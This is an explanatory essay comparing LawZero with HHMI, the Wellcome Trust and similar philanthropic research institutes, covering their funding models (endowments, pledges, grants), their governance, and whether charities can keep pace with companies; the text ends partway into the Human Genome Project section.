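# Philanthropically funded research institutes as precedents for a nonprofit frontier AI lab

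## What is a nonprofit frontier AI lab, and what could older institutes teach it?

A nonprofit frontier AI lab is an organisation without owners that builds, or tries to build, some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, known as frontier AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fund their models with customers' fees and investors' money. A nonprofit has to find the money elsewhere, and it needs a lot, mainly for compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time.

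Some people want nonprofits to do this work anyway, because competition shapes what companies build. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award (computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize), made this case to Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. He said the big labs believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI, and competition then pushes them to build ever more powerful systems. Most of that effort goes into agents, AI systems that act on their own to reach a goal, because agents are the quickest way to make money. A lab with no shareholders to satisfy could build something else.

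OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. Anyone who proposes a new nonprofit lab has to explain why it wouldn't do the same.

Philanthropy has a much longer record in biology and medicine than in AI, and in those fields it has sometimes paid for research that rich companies were pursuing at the same time. This is why older institutes are worth examining. Understanding their record requires knowing what a nonprofit can do with money and what kinds of funding it can get.

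### What a nonprofit may do with its money

Despite the name, a nonprofit may take in more than it spends, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who founded it, fund it or run it. Lawyers call this the non-distribution constraint. Most of the other differences between a nonprofit and a company follow from it, including that a nonprofit has no owners, pays no dividends and has no shares to sell. Within limits that vary by country and legal form, a nonprofit may charge for services, license patents, borrow, pay good salaries and own shares in companies.

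The last of these matters most when a lab needs a large sum at once. A company that investors value at $10 billion and that needs $1 billion for chips can issue $1 billion of new shares, and its existing owners will still hold about 91% of it. Investors buy the new shares because they expect them to rise in value. A nonprofit that needs the same amount can offer donors only the good that the chips might do. It could borrow, but a lender will ask what income would repay the loan. It could also put the work into a company that it owns and let that company sell shares, which is roughly what OpenAI did, but then outside investors have a claim on the part of the organisation that does the work.

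Having no owners also changes who controls a nonprofit. Shareholders can vote out a company's directors, and a rich enough buyer can acquire the company. Nobody can buy a nonprofit this way, and its bylaws determine whether the members, the sitting directors, or sometimes the founder choose the directors. A donor who pays most of the salaries may also have a lot of influence that the bylaws don't mention.

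### Paying for research without investors

Suppose an institute costs $40 million a year to run.

The institute could live on an endowment, which is capital that an institution owns and invests, spending part of its value each year. The share it spends is the payout rate, usually 3.5% to 5%. At 4%, a $40 million budget requires a $1 billion endowment. If the investments return 7% in a year when prices rise by 3%, the fund stands at $1.03 billion after paying for the year's research, which buys as much as $1 billion did a year earlier. At those rates, the institute could continue indefinitely. But a market fall that wiped out a quarter of a $1 billion fund would cut a 4% payout to $30 million. Many endowed institutions soften such cuts by basing the payout on the fund's average value over several years.

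Preserving a billion-dollar endowment to spend $40 million a year ties up a lot of money. A spend-down, which uses up the capital over a fixed period, requires far less. With a 5% return, about $310 million would cover the same budget for ten years. Alternatively, the institute could spend down the full billion at about $130 million a year over the same period. A donor who thinks the coming decade matters more than the ones after it, as many people who worry about AI do, might well prefer that.

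Many institutes never own capital on this scale. They have a pledge, which is a donor's promise of future money. Say the donor promises $400 million in ten yearly payments of $40 million. After two years, the institute has received $80 million, and the donor still owns the other $320 million. The donor may die, lose a fortune or lose interest before paying the rest. Courts will enforce some pledges, but suing its main supporter is a poor way for an institute to secure its funding.

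Recurring grants are shorter commitments, and the funder decides every year or every few years whether to renew them. A three-year grant of $120 million gives our institute the same $40 million a year as the endowment does, but hiring senior scientists becomes difficult before the third year, because few will leave a secure post for a job with eighteen months of funding left.

Restrictions on how money may be spent are separate from how long it lasts. Core funding supports the institute as a whole, and the institute's leaders decide how to allocate it. A restricted gift may be spent only on a purpose the donor has named. If the whole $40 million is core funding, a director who decides in March that a $10 million project has failed can spend what remains of the project's money on chips in April. If a donor gave that $10 million only for the failed project, the director has to persuade the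 donor to allow another use, return the money or keep the project going. A one-year grant can be core funding, while an endowment can come with restrictions that can leave a rich institute without money for what it most needs.

Much large-scale giving passes through private foundations. In US law, a private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company, and it follows stricter rules than charities with broad public support. The Gates Foundation is one, and it is among the backers of the lab that comes closest to testing the idea of a nonprofit frontier AI lab.

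### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. Desmarais (2025), in *'Godfather' of AI Yoshua Bengio launches non-profit to make AI safer*, described it as a Canada-based nonprofit that would put safe and honest AI first. It aims to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. According to the World Economic Forum, LawZero wants to use such a system to speed up scientific discovery, oversee AI agents and understand AI's risks.

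LawZero has no plan to compete with the companies' agents, which is one reason to doubt that it is a frontier lab. But the second of those uses, overseeing powerful agents, may still require systems near the frontier. An overseer has to be good enough to understand what the agents are doing, and one that falls far behind them may be of little use. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president and executive director, speaks of "highly-capable" systems. How close to the frontier they would have to be is an open technical question, and the answer makes a large difference to the cost.

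The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes LawZero as a Canadian nonprofit corporation, established in May 2025, that developed inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. In Canada, a nonprofit corporation is not automatically a registered charity. Charity status, which lets an organisation give donors receipts for tax relief, needs separate approval from the tax authority.

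LawZero started small, with a reported US$30 million from funders who included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents* (McIntyre, 2025). *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that by late August the total had passed US$35 million and the Gates Foundation had added a grant of undisclosed size. That grant was to help develop new benchmarks and algorithms, so it may well be restricted. Goldman also names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute as funders, both of which have a particular interest in risks to human survival.

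The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports a staff of roughly 40, which Ramadori hoped to raise to 100 within a year and to well over 300 later. If each person costs US$250,000 a year (an assumption, and a modest one for AI researchers), 40 people cost US$10 million a year, and US$35 million would last about three and a half years. With 300 people, the annual cost rises to US$75 million, and the money would last less than six months. These estimates exclude compute.

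LawZero therefore sought more money, and governments offered it. On February 14, 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation that named LawZero's work as a possible joint area. Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" and that LawZero was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). On September 16, at a conference in Montreal, the two governments announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, or about US$215 million at 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar. That was about six times what LawZero was known to have raised a year earlier.

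LawZero's own headline (LawZero, 2026) announced "a commitment of up to $300M", which states a maximum but no minimum. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, was less careful and wrote that LawZero had "secured" the full sum. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, gives no split between the two countries, no number of years and no conditions. A weak clue to Canada's share comes from The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a second-hand summary of the February news, in which an unnamed source put the sum then under discussion with Ottawa at more than $100 million. If that figure held, Canada would be providing at least a third of the maximum.

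The annual amount depends on the missing number of years. C$300 million is C$100 million a year over three years, or C$30 million a year over ten. The governments mean LawZero to spend the money, and nobody has proposed making it an endowment, which would yield C$12 million a year at a 4% payout. As uses for the money, Fortin lists a larger international research team and a high-capacity computing facility, part of it in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero also plans an office in Berlin.

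This reliance on government funding is hard to reconcile with one of LawZero's reasons for being a nonprofit, quoted by Riehl, which is to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Nonprofit status removes pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't insulate a lab from a government that provides most of its funding, whether or not Ottawa and Berlin ever try to use that position.

The people who would have to resist such pressure are the directors. In January 2026 LawZero (2026) named six of them:

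- Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, who chairs the board
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian
- Sir John Rose, former chief executive of Rolls-Royce
- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila
- Bengio

Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate Global Advisory Council. The two bodies are meant to oversee strategy and protect the mission, and in their first year they are also meant to guide fundraising and plans for compute. Bengio told Goldman that LawZero faces decisions that are "not just technical", such as whom to work with and how to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination".

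The board is distinguished, and four of its six members come from outside Bengio's institutions. But Bengio is a director as well as co-president and scientific director, and Pisano runs the institute that Bengio founded and still advises. LawZero's announcement also doesn't specify who can appoint and remove directors, the rule that would matter most in a dispute.

### Three tests and four institutes

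LawZero is too young to show whether its arrangements work, but older institutes can show whether theirs do, provided the same questions are asked about each.

One test of how secure an institute's funding is would be how long it could keep going if its main funder withdrew tomorrow. An endowed institute might barely be affected, while one on a three-year grant would have at most three years. LawZero, based on what it has announced, would have whatever remained of its donations and whatever the two governments had already paid.

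Bylaws only partly show who can change the institute's direction. It also helps to look at who got their way when a founder, a donor and the scientists wanted different things. The death of a founder is often the most informative episode, because it shows whether the institute had become more than one person's project.

An institute sustained leading-edge work if its results matched or beat the best commercial ones on the same task through at least two generations of the technology. One generation is not enough because a well-funded charity can take the lead once with a good idea and good timing. A frontier lab has to lead, or at least keep up, repeatedly against rivals who can spend the revenue from one model on the next.

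This last test is harsh, and arguably unfair to medical charities, many of which set out to do the work that companies neglect. An institute can fail it and still have been an excellent use of money. But a lab that aims to work near the frontier has chosen to be compared with companies, so the test has to apply to it.

Four institutes make useful comparisons because they have all spent philanthropic money on large-scale research in fields where companies also worked. They differ in how they got the money and how they use it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which the aviator and industrialist Howard Hughes founded in 1953, employs biologists and lets most of them work in laboratories at universities across the United States. The Arc Institute, a biology institute founded in Palo Alto, California, in 2021, also employs its scientists but relies on pledges for funding. The Wellcome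 Trust in London, established in 1936 under the will of the drug maker Henry Wellcome, mainly gives grants to scientists who work for other institutions.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014. It is the only one of the four that builds general language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. It publishes the models' training data and code as well as their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It is therefore the closest match to LawZero, and the other three are better evidence about money and control than about AI.

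The four institutes are also a sample biased toward success, since all of them lasted long enough and had enough money to become well known. A new lab would learn at least as much from research charities that ran out of money after a few years, but those are harder to find.

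## How did the Howard Hughes Medical Institute become independent, and did its way of funding work?

HHMI funds its work from its investments, so it does not need donors. Its net assets were $27.6 billion at the end of August 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). It spends most of its budget on research by its own scientists.

For its first thirty years, the institute was very different from what it is today. Howard Hughes controlled it outright, it spent little on research, and the tax authorities had good reason to doubt that it was a charity. It became independent only after Hughes died, through a lawsuit and the sale of a defence company, and hardly any of this was planned.

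### A charity with one trustee

Hughes had talked about paying for medical research since his youth. At 19 he wrote a will that called for a research institution, and in 1951 he began paying six physician-scientists with his own money (Wernick 2018, *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*). But the events that led him to set up HHMI in 1953 had little to do with medicine.

The journalist Joel Brinkley told that story in *The Richest*, published in the *New York Times* in 1986. He reported that senior staff at Hughes's main company, which made aircraft parts for the Pentagon, were threatening to resign because Hughes wouldn't make decisions or let anyone else make them. In September 1953 the Secretary of the Air Force, Harold Talbott, gave Hughes 90 days to fix the problem or lose his defence contracts. On the ninetieth day, December 17, Hughes filed papers in Delaware for a new Hughes Aircraft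 Company and for HHMI, and gave the institute all of the company's stock.

This satisfied the Air Force and brought Hughes millions of dollars in tax deductions, but it gave HHMI almost nothing to spend. The institute began $18 million in debt, and for ten years most of the money it got from Hughes Aircraft went back to Hughes's other company to pay for leases and loans. In its first full year HHMI spent less than $45,000 on research. Wernick puts the total for the 23 years up to Hughes's death at $63 million, or less than $3 million a year.

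HHMI's charter gave all control to "a Trustee", and Hughes was the only one. He rarely used the position. The judge who later had to work out who was in charge found only one resolution in the minute book between the founding and 1968, an inconsequential one from 1955 (Brown, 1984, *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*). A board of medical advisers chose the scientists, often on the recommendation of colleagues and friends.

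The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled in 1955 that HHMI was "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". In 1957 the IRS reversed itself and recognised HHMI as a tax-exempt charity. Less than three months earlier, Hughes had lent $205,000 without interest to Donald Nixon, whose brother Richard was then vice president. Brinkley found no apparent reason for the reversal. The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the loan led to the ruling.

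On paper HHMI was rich throughout this period. By 1982 Hughes Aircraft had 64,300 employees and annual sales of $4.4 billion, while HHMI, its sole owner, spent about $39 million on research. An owner can normally insist on dividends, but until 1976 the same man controlled both the charity and the company, and afterwards HHMI's executive committee went along with whatever the company's managers wanted. A nonprofit AI lab funded by a company it owns could have the same problem, because the shares do the charity little good until someone independent of the company votes them.

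### Who runs a charity when its founder dies?

The charter allowed Hughes to name his successor as trustee, or to specify how others should choose one. He never did either, and his advisers had worried about it since 1956. In 1968 one of them, the lawyer Raymond Cook, drafted bylaws with a sentence that let the executive committee name new trustees if Hughes failed to. The committee adopted the bylaws without telling Hughes.

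Hughes found out the following year and was furious. In May 1970 he had the bylaws revoked and made Cook and a colleague resign from the committee. The lawyer who wrote the next draft removed everything Hughes might read as a limit on his power.

When Hughes died on April 5, 1976, it was therefore unclear who had the right to run HHMI, and with it one of the country's largest defence contractors. In practice, two members of the executive committee, Frank William Gay and Chester Davis, were in charge. In 1978, Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, who was administering Hughes's estate in Delaware, went to court. The committee responded by amending the charter to abolish the position of trustee and transfer the trustee's powers to the committee.

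The court removed Lummis from the case. *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Marvel, 1979) held that Hughes had kept no financial interest in the charity, so his powers as trustee ended when he died and were not property that anyone could inherit. Only the attorney general could sue to enforce the charity's purposes. The ruling protected HHMI from Hughes's heirs, who might otherwise have had a claim to control a company worth billions. It also meant that the scientists and universities that depended on HHMI could not have sued if the attorney general had taken no interest.

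The remaining dispute was over a twenty-word sentence in the 1971 bylaws, which would have given control to the executive committee if Hughes had really approved it. His approval was hard to establish because by then he dealt with the world almost entirely through a few aides, who carried messages mostly by word of mouth. His secretary had not seen him since 1961.

In January 1984 Brown settled the matter with a compromise. According to Brinkley, the attorney general and the existing institute would each choose four trustees for a new board, and those eight would pick a ninth. Bartholomew Dalton, the attorney general's 30-year-old deputy, had spent much of his career on sex-crime cases. He looked for candidates in published lists of rich and influential Americans, and wanted people "not intimidated by large sums of money".

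The new trustees included the president of the University of Chicago, a former chairman of the chemical company DuPont, and Donald Fredrickson, who had run the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Gay and Lummis, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, also got seats. The institute's previous leaders stayed on the board but no longer controlled it.

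HHMI outgrew its difficult founder only because Hughes was careless. If he had named a loyal successor, there would have been no vacancy for a court to fill, and the 1953 arrangement might have lasted for decades. A new lab can copy some of what helped, such as a gift that neither the donor nor the heirs can take back and a board on which the founder's people are a minority. It would be unwise to leave the board's makeup to a judge, as happened at HHMI eight years after Hughes died.

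### Turning a company into an endowment

The new board met for the first time in May 1984 and made Fredrickson HHMI's first full-time president. All the institute's assets were still in one company. The Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985) reported that the trustees concluded in January 1985 that prudence required them to diversify. They were also under pressure from the IRS, which had argued for years that HHMI did too little research to deserve its tax status. The IRS's case would probably have forced a sale eventually.

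General Motors outbid Ford and Boeing for Hughes Aircraft with an offer of about $5.2 billion. It paid $2.7 billion in cash and the rest in a new class of General Motors stock, whose value it guaranteed for three years. The price was nearly 20 times Hughes Aircraft's 1984 profit, while the market valued many of its competitors at 10 to 15 times theirs. The sale closed on December 20, 1985, and left HHMI with a bigger endowment than the Ford Foundation's, which had been the largest until then.

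HHMI's spending shows how much the court case and the sale changed.

| Year | HHMI's annual spending or budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $4 million | Wernick |
| 1978 | $15 million | Wernick |
| 1981 | $18 million | Brinkley |
| 1983 | $56 million | Brinkley |
| 1986 | more than $180 million (planned) | Brinkley |
| 1988 | $230 million | Wernick |
| 2025 | $1,046 million | HHMI |

HHMI's spending tripled between 1981 and 1983, before the new trustees arrived and the sale took place. Brinkley reports that HHMI's officers hoped the extra research would help sway the judge. The money had evidently been available already, and the threat of losing control led them to spend some of it.

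The sale also valued the endowment at $5.2 billion. US law required HHMI to spend 3.5% of its endowment on medical research each year, a rule that was hard to apply while the endowment was a private company that nobody had valued. At the sale price, the minimum was $182 million a year. In 1987 HHMI settled with the IRS over the years before the sale, paying the government $35 million and agreeing to spend $500 million on top of the minimum over the following decade.

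### A research organisation, not a foundation

The 3.5% rule applies to HHMI because US tax law classes it as a medical research organization rather than a private foundation, even though one man's gift created its fortune. A medical research organization has to carry out research itself, continuously and in conjunction with hospitals. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* quotes the original intention to have laboratories and "not a general program of giving money away".

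The status frees HHMI from the stricter rules for private foundations, which generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. On $27.6 billion, 5% would be $1.38 billion and 3.5% would be $966 million. HHMI's expenses in the year to August 2025 were $1.046 billion, between those two amounts.

In exchange, HHMI can't simply give money to universities. This helps to explain why a scientist who works in a Harvard laboratory and teaches Harvard students might get a salary from HHMI. Of the $1.046 billion, $847 million went on medical research. Salaries and wages across the institute came to $377 million, and grants to only $29 million. An AI lab could copy the employment arrangement, but it couldn't claim the tax status, which exists only for medical research.

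HHMI no longer has a main funder whose withdrawal could threaten it, and it generally refuses donations. In the 2025 financial year its investments returned $3.1 billion, about three times what it spent, and patents and other sources added $38 million. If its investments earned nothing more, its net assets would still cover spending at the 2025 level for about 26 years. HHMI couldn't redeem $16.9 billion of its investments within a year, but the $11.5 billion it could reach in that time would pay for eleven years. In 2022 investment losses brought its total revenue to minus $2.3 billion, and it still spent $853 million.

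A board of trustees controls HHMI. It meets four times a year, and its members serve five-year terms. No donor or heir is entitled to a seat.

None of this protects the people who depend on HHMI, because an institute with its own money can drop a commitment as abruptly as any donor. In February 2025 it cancelled a programme to make science teaching more inclusive, partway through six-year awards. Its spending on education, fellowships and media fell from $110 million to $66 million that year, though other changes may explain some of the fall.

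### Paying for people

Most academic biologists in the United States depend on NIH grants. The usual grant, the R01, pays for a specific project that the scientist describes in advance. In the mid-2000s, an R01 typically lasted three to five years and averaged $225,000 a year before overheads. The panels that award these grants prefer to see preliminary results, which gives scientists a reason to propose work they have already partly done.

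In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. They gave him the money but advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had good results in time.

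HHMI tries to make such gambles less dangerous. It chooses scientists, whom it calls investigators, and lets them choose their own projects. Under the current terms, HHMI employs an investigator for seven years and pays the host university for laboratory space. It can renew the appointment any number of times, but in its accounts it treats no investigator's renewal as reasonably certain. Someone who loses the appointment gets another two years of support, long enough to look for grants without closing the laboratory. HHMI also has a programme for scientists earlier in their careers, the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars, who get five years and can have five more.

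*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) gives the best description of how renewal worked. Investigators published a median of 25 papers in their first five years, but HHMI asked them to submit only the five they thought most important, with a short plan for the next term. They then defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI. The review took six weeks, while NIH took at least three months to judge a grant.

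HHMI ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's output had no detectable effect on the first decision but clearly affected the second, so an investigator could keep the appointment after one poor term but couldn't expect to keep it after two.

The neuroscientist Eric Kandel, who studied memory in sea snails, told Brinkley that HHMI let him take more of a chance. With NIH money, he would have worried about his funding if he had no results within a year or two. Kandel won a Nobel Prize in 2000. But successes like his and Capecchi's are a poor guide to whether a funding system works, because people rarely write about the risky projects that failed.

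### What the economists compared

Azoulay and colleagues tested whether HHMI's terms led scientists to do more original work. They followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI appoints people who are already doing very well, the economists compared them with 393 scientists who had won one of five prestigious prizes for young researchers, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, rather than with a typical sample of biologists. The prizes were small, and the winners still had to rely on other grants, mainly from NIH.

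Even these two groups differed. Before appointment, the average HHMI investigator had published 8.5 papers that ranked in the top 1% of their year by citations, and the average prize winner 3.7. To correct for this, the economists estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment, *p*, from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They then gave the prize winners different weights. For estimating the effect on those whom HHMI actually chose, a prize winner's weight is

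*p* / (1 − *p*)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.11, so the more HHMI-like scientist counts nine times as much. Four HHMI investigators had records so strong that no prize winner resembled them, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of an HHMI appointment. The economists excluded all 49, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

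Their preferred method adds a second correction, known as difference-in-differences. It compares how much each scientist's output changed from before the appointment to after it, so fixed differences in talent or work ethic between scientists don't affect the result.

On this measure, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. The effect was larger for highly cited papers, with a 55% increase in the number in the top 5% by citations and a 97% increase in the number in the top 1%.

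These figures are imprecise. The standard error on the last one implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%. The estimate also depends on the method. A plain before-and-after comparison without the weights gives 44% more top papers, and a plain comparison of the two groups gives 162% more. All five methods in the study find a positive effect, so it seems fair to conclude that the effect was positive and probably large.

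### Does HHMI simply pick better scientists?

One objection is that HHMI chooses scientists who would have succeeded without it. Wernick notes a similar complaint from some critics, that investigators would have found plenty of money elsewhere. Weighting can correct only for what the economists could measure, and the selection panels, which read each candidate's plans closely, may have spotted promise that didn't yet show in citation records. The ideal comparison would have been with scientists who narrowly missed an appointment, but the economists had no data on them.

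Timing is one piece of evidence against this. For about three years after appointment, the investigators and the weighted prize winners performed almost identically, and the gap opened only after four or five years. If HHMI were merely choosing people whose careers were already rising, we would expect a gap sooner. The delay makes more sense if the investigators had used their freedom to start something new, as several told the economists they had. Their papers also shared fewer subject keywords with their earlier work than the prize winners' papers did with theirs.

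Azoulay and colleagues put more weight on failures. They counted a paper as a flop if it was cited less, relative to other papers from its year, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. HHMI investigators had 35% more flops, which seems hard to explain if they were just better scientists, but would fit with their taking bigger risks.

This argument is weaker than it first appears, because the investigators published more papers overall. With the weighting methods that the economists used for flops, total papers rose by about 25% and flops by 31% or 37%, depending on the version. The difference between the increases in total papers and flops is well within the margin of error, so the share of papers that flopped may hardly have changed. One of the two estimates for flops is also only marginally significant, and the economists found no statistically reliable increase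 in the number of papers in the bottom quarter of all papers by citations.

HHMI's own history provides a rougher test of how much selection matters. Before the 1980s it employed scientists inside universities and paid them well, but it chose them largely through personal connections. Leon Rosenberg, the dean of Yale's medical school, called its laboratory there an "island of luxury", and some of his colleagues thought several of the Hughes scientists were less able than the regular faculty. Their opinion may have come partly from envy, but it suggests that security and money didn't achieve much until Fredrickson replaced personal connections with rigorous searches.

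So HHMI picks better scientists, and its support probably helps them as well. The study can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. HHMI's research budgets were generous, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants, which matters a good deal to a donor with a fixed sum to give away. The economists add that the reviews take up a lot of eminent scientists' time and might get worse if HHMI expanded greatly.

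There are two further difficulties in applying this evidence to a frontier AI lab. First, the study compares academics with other academics, so it can't show whether HHMI's scientists would keep up with a rich company. Evidence on that has to come from individual cases, such as the protein research of David Baker, an HHMI investigator. Second, HHMI's method suits a field in which a good idea needs a laboratory of 10 to 25 people. If fifty researchers need the same cluster of chips to train a large model, they can't all follow their own plans, and somebody has to choose which plans go ahead.

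### Janelia and AI@HHMI

HHMI also runs something closer to a single large lab. In 2001 it announced plans for a $500 million research complex in Loudoun County, Virginia, and in 2006 it opened the Janelia Research Campus there. It modeled the campus on Bell Labs (AT&T's research arm) and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Scientists at Janelia work in small groups on one site, with engineers and expensive shared equipment nearby.

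HHMI borrowed to build it, issuing $500 million of tax-exempt bonds in 2003. It doesn't have to repay any of them before 2038 unless bondholders ask for their money back early. In the 2025 financial year it paid about 2.5% interest on the debt. Lenders could rely on the endowment for repayment, and HHMI has enough cash and marketable securities to redeem the bonds on demand. An endowment can therefore help an institute raise a large sum at once without selling its investments.

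Janelia's two main aims at the start were to learn how circuits of nerve cells process information and to build better tools for seeing them. Eric Betzig, one of its group leaders, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for microscopy that shows details too small for ordinary light microscopes to resolve. In 2020 Janelia and Google published a wiring diagram of about 25,000 nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain, with a charity and a rich company working together instead of competing.

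Janelia has since reorganised its work around research areas it plans to pursue for about fifteen years each. One covers the brain mechanisms behind cognition, and a newer one, 4D cellular physiology, covers how cells behave inside living tissue over time. A planned end date lets Janelia change direction without treating the old subject as a failure. Fifteen years is a long time in AI, so a lab near the frontier would have to reconsider its research areas far more often.

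HHMI's latest change is a move into AI. In its 2024 financial year it announced AI@HHMI, a ten-year, $500 million programme. According to Impala's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the aim is to support AI-driven projects and bring AI into every stage of research. Janelia plans to hire AI scientists and put them in teams with other specialists to work on problems too large for an ordinary academic laboratory. Nelson Spruston, who became Janelia's director in the same financial year, is responsible for its part of the programme. He is a neuroscientist and has had a laboratory there since 2011.

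The sum is more than twice the maximum that Canada and Germany have offered LawZero, and HHMI could promise it without asking a donor or a government for money. Spread evenly, it is $50 million a year, about 5% of HHMI's spending. HHMI means to use AI to do biology and has no plan to build a general-purpose model, so AI@HHMI tests whether a charity can use AI well, which costs much less to attempt. The programme is little more than two years old. HHMI gives a single investigator seven years before deciding on renewal, and by that standard it is too early to judge the programme.

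## How did the Wellcome Trust come to fund a race against Celera, and who won?

The Wellcome Trust's record, unlike HHMI's, includes a direct test of whether scientists paid by a charity can keep up with a company attempting the same thing. In 1998 a new American company, soon to be called Celera Genomics, set out to read the human genome and sell access to the results. A public project, funded mainly by the US government and Wellcome, was already working on the same genome. A day after the company's launch, Wellcome promised another £110 million so that a free version would exist too.

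Wellcome could move that fast, as few charities could, because its trustees had spent much of the previous twelve years selling the drug company their founder had left them.

### Selling the founder's company

Henry Wellcome and Silas Burroughs, both Americans, started a drug business in London in 1880. Wellcome became its sole owner after Burroughs died. *Hard Sell* (Deer, 1994) dates Wellcome's will documents to 1932. When he died in 1936, all the shares passed to trustees, who were to use the income for medical research.

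For the next fifty years the Trust owned the whole company and had no other assets, according to The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes*. The company's dividends paid for the Trust's grants. This worked better than the arrangement at the early HHMI, which received almost nothing from Hughes Aircraft, but it made medical researchers' funding depend on one firm's drug sales.

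In 1986 the trustees listed the company on the stock market and sold 21% of it. The company wanted tradable shares to pay for acquisitions, and the trustees had begun to worry about having all their money in one company. The sale did little to diversify their holdings, because the remaining shares rose so much that by 1992 they made up about 95% of the Trust's income-producing assets, according to Wellcome Collection's *The Wellcome Trust International Share Offer Dossier*.

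The trustees wanted to sell more shares, but Henry Wellcome's will did not allow it, so they had to ask the High Court, which has special powers over charities, to modify the will. The court agreed on April 30, 1992, and in July the Trust sold another 39.5% of the company to investors in Britain and abroad for £2.3 billion. In 1995 it sold most of the rest to Glaxo, a rival drug maker, which took the company over. The merger left the Trust with only 4.7% of the combined firm. By 1999 the Trust had assets of about £12 billion, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*.

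The trustees had sold 60.5% of the company before Deer's article appeared. The investigation could therefore have caused only the last step in the breakup of the founder's empire, although an introduction to the article's reprint credits it with the breakup.

The portfolio that replaced the company stood at £39.9 billion at the end of September 2025, up from £37.6 billion a year earlier. Wellcome Trust's *Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts the total at £35.7 billion after subtracting all liabilities. Wellcome spent £1.9 billion on its charitable work that year and hopes to spend £16 billion over the ten years to 2032. Its investments are its only source of funds and have returned an average of 13.2% a year since 1985. That was a very good period for investors, and the managers of a new endowment shouldn't expect it to be repeated. In late 2023, Wellcome's investment committee thought 4%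 a year after inflation was realistic for the next decade.

The 2011 version of the Wellcome Trust's constitution also lets the trustee use income and capital "without distinction", as long as it balances present needs against future ones. In practice Wellcome tries at least to preserve the value of its investments, but nothing in its founding documents would stop it from spending much faster on something urgent.

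### A board that chooses its own members

Wellcome's sole trustee is a company, The Wellcome Trust Limited. The company has no shares, and its only members are its directors, whom Wellcome calls governors. It had nine governors in September 2021, and Wellcome Trust's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2022) reports no controlling party above them.

The governors appoint new governors to renewable three-year terms, on the advice of a committee of the board. No heir, donor, government or drug company gets a seat. Wellcome (2024) acknowledges that this leaves it without the people who usually hold an organisation to account, and describes itself as accountable to society instead. But society has no vote, so the governors answer mainly to one another day to day.

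The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, provides an outside check. Two-thirds of the governors can amend most of the constitution, but they can't change the charity's purposes or give themselves the power to dissolve it. To change how governors are appointed, they need the Commission's prior written approval or must apply for a formal legal scheme. Such a board is hard for outsiders to take over, but it is also hard to correct if it slowly goes wrong as each generation of governors chooses successors who agree with it.

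In 1998, the Wellcome Trust's governors could commit a large sum without persuading anyone else. They also no longer controlled a drug company, so they didn't have to consider how free genetic data would affect its business.

### The public project before Celera

A genome is the full set of an organism's DNA. Sequencing it means finding the order of its bases, chemical units of four kinds, written A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion bases. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a fifteen-year effort with a budget of US$3 billion and eventually involved about twenty groups in six countries.

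Wellcome's part of the work took place at the Sanger Centre, now the Wellcome Sanger Institute, in Hinxton near Cambridge. Wellcome had set it up around the time of the 1992 share sale, and the biologist John Sulston ran it. The centre and a laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis were sequencing the genome of a worm, which has about 100 million bases. This was good practice for the human genome, which is thirty times as large.

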